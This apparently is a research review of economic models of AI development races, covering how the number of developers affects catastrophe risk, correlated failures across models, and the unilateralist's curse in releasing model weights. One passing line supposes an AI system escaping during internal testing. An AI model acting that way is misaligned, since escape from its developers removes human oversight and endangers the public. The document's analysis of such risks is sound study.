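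A team in third place would have to give up even more safety to win, so it doesn't affect the outcome. Extra teams increase the danger here only because they tend to bring the top two closer together. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is less than e. For larger μ, we add (μ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)μ^n], because a lead of more than e can't raise safety above 1.

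### Two teams compared with five

These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What teams know | e = 1, μ = 1, two teams | e = 1, μ = 1, five teams | e = 0.5, μ = 4, two teams | e = 0.5, μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but they show how much the effect of extra teams depends on the conditions. When enmity is at its maximum and recklessness can make up for any lack of skill, adding three teams increases the risk whatever the teams know about capabilities. When enmity is lower and skill matters more, teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, stay completely safe until there are nine of them, when the risk becomes 11%. If all capabilities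 are public instead, going from two teams to five more than doubles the risk, because the share of races in which the leader is less than 0.5 ahead rises from 23% to 49%.

The exception is the middle row on the right, where five teams are slightly safer than two. At an enmity of 0.5, the risks for two and five teams are equal when μ³ = 54, which is a μ of about 3.8, and both are then around 5%. At lower values of μ, extra teams increase the risk. For example, at a μ of 3, the risk rises from 8.3% with two teams to 16.7% with five. At a μ of 6, it falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

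More teams can help here because the winner is the strongest team in a larger group, and strong teams take few risks. This benefit has to outweigh the harm from every team being less careful when it has more rivals. At a μ of 4, two teams are both too weak to choose complete safety in 14% of races, and the average chance of disaster in those races is one in three. With five teams, all of them are too weak in 24% of races, but the average chance of disaster in those races is only one in six, because the winner is usually close to the level at which it would be completely safe.

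This is a weak argument for having many developers. At the same values of μ and e, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with three or four, then rises to 4.0% with five, 6.4% with six and 12.5% with seven. It keeps rising with more teams because each new rival makes teams less careful, while the winner's capability can't exceed μ. If enmity is 1, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 7.3. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most useful way to change the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. They thought splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams didn't know one another's capabilities.

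### Whether it is dangerous to know more about rivals

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised that knowledge could be harmful. In the right half of the table, the risk with two teams is zero when neither knows any team's capability, 4.7% when each knows only its own, and 12% when each also knows the other's. But more knowledge can also reduce the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know both. Knowing both becomes more dangerous only when μ is above about 1.7. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams share information when capability and enmity are both low and keep it secret when either is higher, though they noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

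Much of the harm in the model comes from its assumption that the highest score always wins. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, explains that when two developers are equally careful, cutting safety is worthwhile only if the percentage fall in safety is less than the enmity times the percentage rise in the chance of winning. With an enmity of 0.5, a 10% cut in safety has to raise the chance of winning by more than 20%. If two developers know that they are level and the highest score always wins, even the tiniest cut turns a possible loss into a certain win, so it is always worth making. Under uncertainty, a tiny cut has only a tiny effect on the chance of winning. In a comment on the post, the person who had summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter argued that such jumps in the chance of winning mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody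 is sure who will win and a developer that comes second can still capture a lot of value. The commenter concluded that a bit more information about rivals probably isn't a problem.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the size of this jump adjustable. Their model has two states, which choose safety as before, but a state with score k₁ beats a state with score k₂ with probability

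exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, we get back the model of 2013.

At every level of decisiveness, states are still at least as safe knowing nobody's capability as knowing only their own. The effect of learning about a rival depends on the decisiveness, m. States compete less hard when they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions drastically when they learn they are close. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when m is above 6. In less decisive races, states gain too little from cutting corners to do much of it, even when they know they are close. The difference may also be small in very decisive races. With the same enmity and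 μ, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are private or public.

So it matters how decisive AI development is, but nobody has measured that either. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which idea will work and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. By that reasoning, decisiveness is probably higher now than in 2013, since scaling laws give developers some idea of what they will gain from more compute.

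Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases are less helpful. In the missile race of the 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated how many long-range missiles his country had, and the United States, believing it was behind, quickly built up its arsenal. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They take this as an example of the danger when capabilities are private and a state thinks it is far behind. The case is good evidence that a state can overreact to a bluff, but it mostly shows the United States building more missiles, which isn't the same as building them less safely.

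Both models also leave out what happens over time, because each team chooses its level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that the 2013 model therefore doesn't address how teams watch and respond to their rivals. In their own model, two firms keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, it can stop knowing that its rival will see this and, once the risk is high enough, will want to stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Learning this faster can still do harm at first, when the firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, because it makes each more willing to wait for the other to stop first.

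*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, finds that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that abandons restraint can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Together, these models suggest that it can be dangerous for close rivals to learn how strong they are, but that neither will slow down unless it can see what the other is doing. Both effects are relevant to current developers, which can test one another's released models but not their unreleased ones.

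There is a little evidence that people respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found that players who were behind tended to make more unsafe choices than players who were ahead. This result was exploratory, because they looked for it after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses.

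### The assumptions about teams and prizes

The abstract of the 2016 journal version, *Racing to the precipice*, added the condition that the results should hold up in more realistic models. Four of the model's assumptions are especially important to the claim that extra teams are dangerous.

The model takes the number of teams, n, as given, so it can't show why a team would join the race or stay out. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) let firms decide when to enter. A first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but too few may enter if they wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. If firms behave like this, the number of developers at any moment partly reflects how dangerous they think it is to go first. In the 2013 model, adding a team also takes no resources from the others, and a merger removes a team without making any other team stronger.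 Real developers compete for the same chips and researchers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn have firms share a fixed pool of resources. Later models that change such details give different results for the effect of an extra rival.

The model also assumes that all teams are alike before the race begins, so a newcomer is as likely as anyone else to turn out the strongest. This is clearly false of most companies that have just crossed a compute threshold. When all capabilities are public, a newcomer that finishes third or lower has no effect in this model, so n is best understood as the number of teams with a real chance of coming first or second. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, partly supports this reading, because in its model a laggard that isn't very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.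 However, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

The model also assumes a single winner, and its predictions are less alarming if the prize is shared. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate a fraction τ of any enormous profits to good causes, so firms have less to lose if a rival wins. The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how much less a firm values the donations than its own profits, on the same scale as enmity. If firms pledge half and d is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. With public capabilities and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 67% to 49% with two teams and from 83% to 73% with five. In this example, two teams without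 the pledge are safer than five with it.

AI companies may already share the prize to some extent, even without a pledge. Writers in Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy whatever the leader learns. If they are right, losing one round hurts a developer much less than the model assumes, which should make it more careful. But developers would also be tempted to cut corners again with every new AI model. A commenter on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* suggested that the real problem is a long series of rounds, each of which gives whoever has invested most in capability more money and power for the next.

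Finally, the 2013 model is too optimistic because it counts only the winner's safety, when a losing team may also have run dangerous tests during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. When neither state knows any capabilities and enmity is 0.9, shifting from full weight on the winner to equal weights reduces each state's safety by 45%. If μ is 1.44 and the higher score always wins, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44, so the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 56%. Safety falls because precautions slow a state down as much as before but now protect it from only part of the danger, since the rest depends on its rival.

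## Later race models, which disagree about extra rivals

In the 2013 model, a team that cuts corners faces the resulting danger only if it wins, and each extra rival makes winning less likely. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) instead models a race in which a reckless developer can cause a catastrophe whether it wins or loses. He finds that two developers can be the most dangerous number, with each further one making the race safer.

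### A danger that depends on the least careful developer

Polborn begins with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. If that had been possible, the danger would have depended on the most powerful bomb exploded, and a weaker bomb built by someone else would not have increased it.

In the model, each of N players chooses x, which measures how *little* it restrains its technology. Somewhere there is a critical level of x that leads to catastrophe. It is the same for everyone, and nobody knows where it is. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the highest x that any player chooses. If there is no catastrophe, player i wins with probability

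xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

where α is the decisiveness of the contest. If α is close to 0, the contest is almost a lottery, and if α is very large, the least restrained player almost always wins. Winning is worth π (a variable here, not 3.14), losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1.

In equilibrium, everyone chooses the same x, because a player below the highest level could loosen its restraint and improve its chances without adding any danger. Suppose one of these equal players loosens its restraint by 1%. Its chance of winning was 1/N, and it goes up by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. The cost depends on the survival elasticity ε, which is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when x rises by 1%. If survival falls from 60% to 58.8%, for example, that is a fall of 2%, so ε is 2. A catastrophe costs the player 1, plus the π/N that it could otherwise expect to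 win. Loosening doesn't pay as long as the gain is no larger than the cost, which gives Polborn's condition:

(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε

A larger left side means that the players need a greater danger to hold them back, so they end up with less restraint. N appears in it twice. The fraction (N − 1)/N² falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many. But 1 + π/N falls too, because each player has less to lose when its chance of the prize is small. The value of the prize determines which effect is stronger. With α = 1, the left side is:

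| Players | π = 0.5 | π = 3 | π extremely large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.073 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.208 | 0.900 |

In Polborn's worked example, the danger rises in proportion to x, and if the left side equals L, the chance of catastrophe is L/(1 + L). With π at 0.5, the chance is 9.1% for two developers, 6.8% for five and 4.1% for ten. A single developer would have nobody to beat and take no risk, so most of the harm comes from the first rival.

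Three players are worse than two if π is above 1. Adding a player to a race of N increases the left side if π is above N² − N − 1, which is 1 for the third player, 5 for the fourth and 11 for the fifth. A player with a π of 1 is indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that bet, so he considers a π below 1 a mild assumption. That is convincing if the catastrophe is human extinction. But he also applies the model to lesser catastrophes, such as AI replacing most jobs too quickly for society to cope. In that case, a company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses might well take the bet, and its π could be far above 1.

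### Three limits on the good news about extra players

Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium in Polborn's model, however many players there are. If everyone else is maximally reckless, a careful player reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. The benefit of extra players therefore applies only to the *best* equilibrium. Polborn gives a reason to expect that equilibrium, which is that it is the only one that survives if players move one after another and see what earlier players chose. But AI developers can't usually see each other's precautions well enough to rely on this.

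The condition also rules out gains only from small changes in restraint, but a player can gain from a large change when the contest is decisive. With α at 30 and π at 0.1, the condition gives a 42% chance of catastrophe for two players and 21% for ten. But at 21%, one of the ten could loosen its restraint by 5%, which would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 32% and the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point. The player would gain from this, so 21% isn't an equilibrium. The chance of catastrophe has to reach about 34% before no player can gain by changing its restraint. Ten players are still safer than two, but by about 7 percentage points instead of 21.

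Finally, the result compares groups of equally eager players. Only the most eager player's π affects the equilibrium, so a new player's eagerness can matter much more than the number of players. If two players each have a π of 0.2 and α is 1, the chance of catastrophe is 4.3%. Adding a third player with the same π would reduce it to 4.0%, but adding one with a π of 0.5 would double it to 8.7%, because the other two would show less restraint to keep up.

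### The assumptions that reverse the result

Polborn's result needs two assumptions that the 2013 model doesn't make, and removing either one makes extra rivals harmful again.

Suppose we keep Polborn's contest but let only the winner's technology cause a catastrophe. A player that loosens its restraint then pays for it only when it wins, which happens with probability 1/N. Dividing the cost by N in this way changes the left side of the condition to

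(N − 1)/N × απ/(1 + π)

With α = 1 and π = 0.5, this is 0.167 for two players, 0.267 for five and 0.300 for ten, so players now become more reckless as their number grows.

Now suppose we combine Polborn's shared danger with the 2013 contest in which teams don't know anyone's capability. In that contest, extra rivals don't reduce the gain from a small cut in safety. Capability has a fixed maximum, so a bigger field has more teams crowded near the top, where a small advantage lets a team overtake more of them. The only remaining effect of a larger N is that each team has less to lose. With π at 0.5, the danger needed to deter teams from cutting safety is 14% higher with five teams than with two.

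Both assumptions are debatable for AI. If a system could escape during internal testing, its developer faces the danger even if a rival is ahead, as in Polborn's model. If the main danger comes from whichever system ends up running much of the economy, the 2013 model fits better. In a contest with many developers, a small advantage is worth less if an outsider can leap far ahead by luck, and more if everyone uses similar methods and finishes close together.

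The effect of extra players also depends on what the losers keep. In the last column of the earlier table, players consider losing as bad as a catastrophe, and the left side rises with every extra player even though both of Polborn's assumptions hold. In the terms of the 2013 model, π equals e/(1 − e), where e is enmity. Polborn's dividing line of π = 1 is therefore an enmity of 0.5, and an enmity of 1 makes π infinite.

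The same effect appears in *Racing to Ruin*, where Fudenberg and Koh also assume that only the most advanced technology creates danger. In their model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. If firms can see each other stop, they never go past a ceiling, the point where the danger of continuing outweighs what a firm would gain by continuing while its rival stands still. In one example, a firm on its own would accept a disaster rate of up to 0.3 (in the model's units), while two equally advanced firms would accept up to 0.8. Their argument for the ceiling also works with more firms. Extending the example to five equally advanced firms raises the limit to 1.1, because each firm then has a smaller share of the profits and more to gain from taking the others' shares.

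In Gan's model, each lab divides its computing between customers, safety and research that makes its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Gan measures a lab's haste by a hurdle, which is how much danger an extra month's delay would have to remove before the lab accepted it. The hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage from a month's head start, Π is the prize and B is what every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe. With Π three times B, Gan's figures are:

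| Labs | Hurdle, per month | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

The levels are illustrative, since Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three labs would use half their computing power for research. The rise from two labs to four also depends on Gan's assumption that extra labs don't by themselves make the industry more dangerous, which means a newcomer makes every other lab's research less dangerous. Gan tries the alternative too, in which each lab's danger doesn't depend on the number of labs.

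In that version, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest depends on N in the same way as the left side of Polborn's condition, with Π/B in place of π. The hurdle is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so a fourth and fifth lab make the others slightly less hasty. The total danger still rises with every lab in the cases Gan calculates, which stop at five, because each lab adds a danger of its own. In Polborn's model, extra players add no danger of their own because all players share a single unknown threshold.

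### More firms sharing the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), which Polborn also co-wrote, with Bueno de Mesquita and a third economist, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

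If each firm has to make its own system safe, splitting the pool among more firms can do harm because each firm has less to spend and may spend a larger share of it on speed. Suppose two firms have 50 units each, and each spends 20 on speed and 30 on safety. If five firms have 20 units each and spend half on speed, the industry's spending on speed rises only from 40 to 50, but each system gets just 10 units of safety work. As this invented example shows, safety work per system can fall sharply even if firms' priorities change only a little.

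With enough firms, the race becomes so dangerous that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this happens the critical market size. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner and a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm. Reaching AGI then has a positive expected value only if the chance that it is safe is above two-thirds. If competition has pushed that chance down to 60%, the winner's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

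Firms keep racing beyond this point because dropping out doesn't protect them. If a rival builds AGI that is just as dangerous, a firm that stayed out can expect −80, which is worse than −20. Every firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, an outcome worth 0, but none can bring that about alone. The University of Chicago's public policy school, where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it (UChicago Harris, 2026). That may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that they believe their own company is safer than its rivals.

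Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms exceeds the critical market size. A plausible reason is that a firm that expects AGI to be valuable spends part of any extra money on safety to protect that value, whereas a firm that expects AGI to do more harm than good races mainly to keep someone else from getting it.

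This complicates proposals to limit developers' access to computing power, because in a market with few firms a limit could take away resources that they would have spent on safety. Dziuda, one of the three, favours combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, according to UChicago Harris. The model also offers some support for credible commitments by firms to go slowly, which should lead their competitors to slow down too, and for a public project that puts safety first, which can make private firms more cautious.

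The result about splitting resources doesn't cover every new competitor. The model assumes that total resources stay fixed, which is true when two firms merge or one splits up. But a start-up that attracts new investors increases the total. In the short run it may still take chips and researchers from existing developers, but over several years its money can pay for more of both. The model's main claim also has only theoretical support so far, and it depends on the same kind of assumptions about who creates the danger that produced Polborn's earlier result.

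### Deploying early although waiting would be better

Firms that race at a negative expected value are also the subject of Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, who considers two states deciding when to deploy AGI. If q is the chance that it is safe, V its value, I the cost of deploying it and D the damage that a catastrophe does to each state, then in a race where the winner takes everything

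- the state that deploys gets qV − (1 − q)D − I
- the other state gets −(1 − q)D.

The damage appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/q. But deploying is better than having no AGI at all only if V is above [I + (1 − q)D]/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". With q at 60%, D at 200 and I at 10, the region runs from about 17 to 150. Doubling D raises the upper end to 283 but doesn't change the lower end, so in Tan's view a worse possible disaster doesn't slow the race.

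Tan argues that this holds for more than two players because the damage still cancels out between any two of them. Even if he is right, the number of players could still matter, because the calculation compares only leading with following and so assumes that somebody is about to deploy. If V is 100 in the example, a state gets −30 by deploying, −80 if its rival deploys instead, and 0 if nobody does. Two states that trust each other to wait will therefore both wait. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable in this way, and replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

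If a state is unsure what others will do, extra rivals give it more reason to deploy first. Deploying first gains it 50 if somebody else was about to deploy and loses it 30 if nobody was, so it should deploy when the chance that somebody will is above 37.5%. Suppose it thinks each rival has a 20% chance of deploying, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will is 20% with one rival and 36% with two, so it waits. With three rivals the chance is 49%, so it deploys, even though each rival is no more likely to deploy than before.

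A state that believes it is more careful than its rivals has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If it thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 60% and a rival's with probability 50%, deploying first reduces its expected damage by 20. This exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so it would rather deploy than follow even if AGI were worth nothing to it. In this case, a larger D makes the race faster. Each state can believe this about the others, although they can't all be right.

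Two of Tan's remedies address the incentives directly. One is a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D to make a state wait as long as it would if the two states maximised their joint payoff. Tan accepts that this is impossible when D is the loss from global ruin. The other remedy is to share the prize, and in the example the loser would need to receive about 47% of it.

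Other models contradict the claim that greater danger never slows a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms earn profits throughout, can pause and resume at any time, and see what the other does. When the danger from running ahead of safety research is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind studied. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is. A firm that pauses can expect its rival to want to pause too, since both would lose their profits in a disaster. Tan's players cannot pause in this way, because the game ends the first time anyone deploys.

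In the model by Choi and colleagues, the chance that the technology is unsafe also determines whether the two firms deploy too early or hold back too much. For a given first-mover advantage, they tend to deploy too early when that chance is fairly low and to hold back too much when it is higher. When it is higher still, neither firm deploys early, which is also what they would choose if they decided jointly.

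Firms are more likely to deploy early when their technologies are similar. A firm gains from moving first only if its own technology is safe, and it takes business from its rival only if the rival's is safe too. Both are more likely to be safe if they were built in similar ways. In Polborn's model, similarity also keeps extra players from adding new dangers, so similarity between AI technologies can make a first rival more harmful and later rivals less harmful.

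### The first rival and later rivals

In most of the models, having one rival is more dangerous than having none, but the models differ on the effect of adding more. Reducing the number of developers from five to two would make the race safer if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, but more dangerous in Polborn's best equilibrium with a π below 1. Neither result applies to going from two developers to one, which would end the race.

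| Model | What N changes | Who causes the catastrophe | From one to two | Beyond two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How likely each team is to win, and how close its rivals are | The winner | Risk rises, unless skill matters so much that teams stay completely safe | Risk usually rises |
| Polborn | How much a small advantage helps, and how much each player has to lose | The least restrained player | Risk rises from zero | Risk falls in the best equilibrium if π is below 1; if π is higher, it rises at first |
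| Fudenberg and Koh | How much profit a firm can take from rivals | The most advanced firm | The highest danger firms accept rises | It rises further if their example is extended |
| Gan | How much of its own danger a lab counts, and how many rivals it can take the prize from | Any lab | Risk rises sharply | Risk rises up to four labs, then levels off at the research limit; with a fixed danger per lab, it rises up to five |
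| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How a fixed pool of resources is divided | A firm that reaches AGI with too little safety | Risk rises | Risk rises, and past the critical size firms race at a negative expected value |
| Tan | How many others might deploy first | Whoever deploys first | Deployment comes earlier if each expects the other to deploy | The damage still cancels out; waiting requires trusting more rivals |
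| Choi and colleagues | Whether firms compete or act as one | Any firm that deploys an unsafe technology | Deployment can be too early or too rare | Not modelled |

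## Each developer as a separate chance of failure

In the race models, rivals make a developer less careful. Extra developers can also add risk without changing anyone's behaviour, simply because each of them might fail. Suppose each of N developers has a chance p of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years, and the developers' failures are independent, so that one failure makes the others no more or less likely. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one is

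1 − (1 − p)^N

If each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over a given period, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6% with five developers and 18.3% with ten. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure. The length of the period matters as much as the number of developers. If 2% were each developer's annual risk, five developers would have a 64% chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years.

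At the opposite extreme, every developer has the same hidden flaw, which causes a catastrophe at all of them or at none. The total risk then stays at 2% however many developers there are. The middle column below shows a case in between, where half of each developer's risk comes from a cause that would affect all of them together.

| Developers | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
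|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.6% | 2.0% |

Shared flaws appear to reduce risk in this table because it gives the chance that *at least one* developer fails. The chance that all five fail is about three in a billion if their risks are independent and 2% if they share all their risk. Similar developers are therefore safer if a single failure would ruin everyone, but more dangerous if the other developers could have contained that failure.

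### How much developers have in common

AI developers train on much of the same public text, buy chips from the same few suppliers and sometimes copy one another's models through distillation. They also use similar safety methods. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes it as a default part of many developers' training. If raters can't recognise a bad answer, the method could fail wherever developers rely on it. The paper checks seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concludes that many of the techniques fail in the same conditions. This analysis is theoretical, but researchers have measured how often models make the same ordinary mistakes.

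Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

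Even unrelated models may share more errors than random choice would produce, because some wrong answers are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They then scored pairs drawn from 38 models from 0, for no more shared errors than chance would give, to 1, for the most possible. To estimate how differently two models work, they measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing the models' writing together, because texts with similar patterns compress well together. The average score for shared errors was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, so even very different models failed together more often than chance would give, though the excess was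 about half that of the most similar pairs.

Forecasts seem to have even more in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other forecasters, so the comparison is rough.

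It isn't clear how far this applies to catastrophes. A training method that produces systems with dangerous aims could do so at every developer that uses it. But a catastrophe could also start with a bribed employee or a manager who skips a test, and similar models don't make those failures happen together. The total risk is probably somewhere between the outer columns of the table, but tests of ordinary mistakes can't show where.

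### Catching one another's failures

Adding developers also adds people and systems that might notice a failure. In an invented example, p stays at 2% and each rival has a 20% chance of spotting another developer's failure in time to stop it.

| Developers | Rivals spot failures independently | Rivals have identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 7.7% |
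| 10 | 2.7% | 14.9% |

When rivals' checks are independent, the risk rises up to about five developers and then falls, because a failure has to get past so many checks. The risk keeps rising if all rivals would miss the same failures, since additional rivals catch nothing that the first would miss. Even with independent checks, adding a second developer reduces the risk only if each has a better than even chance of catching the other's failure.

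Software engineers have long tested whether independent work gives this kind of protection. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that the majority of the programs give. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI models from several developers. In a million test inputs, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the programs had made the same geometry mistake, using the wrong circle to enclose three points.

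Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very bad program produced more than half of all the failures, so much of the gain probably came from outvoting it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems and found a smaller benefit. Groups of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model, so mixing models helps somewhat.

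Having one model check another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Developers' policies can differ more than their models' mistakes do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face wanted help investigating a breach, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. If there had been only one developer, Hugging Face would have had no alternative.

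Variety can be useful even when nothing unexpected happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that when several decision-makers, such as employers choosing among applicants, adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even though the algorithm is more accurate than any of their previous methods.

### The unilateralist's curse

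A catastrophe could also follow from a deliberate decision by a well-meaning developer. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N agents who can each take some step without the others' consent, and who want to take it only if it is good for everyone. Nobody knows the step's true value, V, so each agent makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The step is taken if even one agent goes ahead, so the outcome depends only on the highest estimate.

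If F(x) is the chance that an agent's error is below x, a harmful step goes ahead with probability

1 − F(−V)^N

The earlier formula applies here, with p as the chance that one developer mistakes a harmful step for a good one. Suppose the step is publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and the harm is as large as a typical error of judgement (the step's value V is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1). A single developer would publish with probability 15.9%. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 57.8%, and with ten it is 82.2%. If the harm is twice as large, the chance for five falls to 10.9%, because each is less likely to mistake the step for a good one. The curse is therefore worst for steps whose harm is hard to see. It is weaker if developers rely on the same evidence and advisers, because their errors then tend to coincide.

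Publishing model weights fits this framework well because one developer can do it alone and nobody can reverse it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if a catastrophically dangerous model were public and small enough to run on unmonitored computers, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using it.

Developers have already made different decisions about models with similar abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave only selected users access to a model that was good at finding security flaws, according to The Standard's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model*. In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, after delaying it by two weeks for safety testing. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model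 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a US government institute also put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's selected users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before a comparable model was public. The restrictions gave those users a head start, but the least restrictive developer determined when it ended.

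The curse applies only if a release does more harm than good, so the case doesn't show that Z.ai was wrong. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders. Many technology companies signed a letter that made a similar argument for open weights in general. Anthropic replied that wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers, and that testing before release should settle the question.

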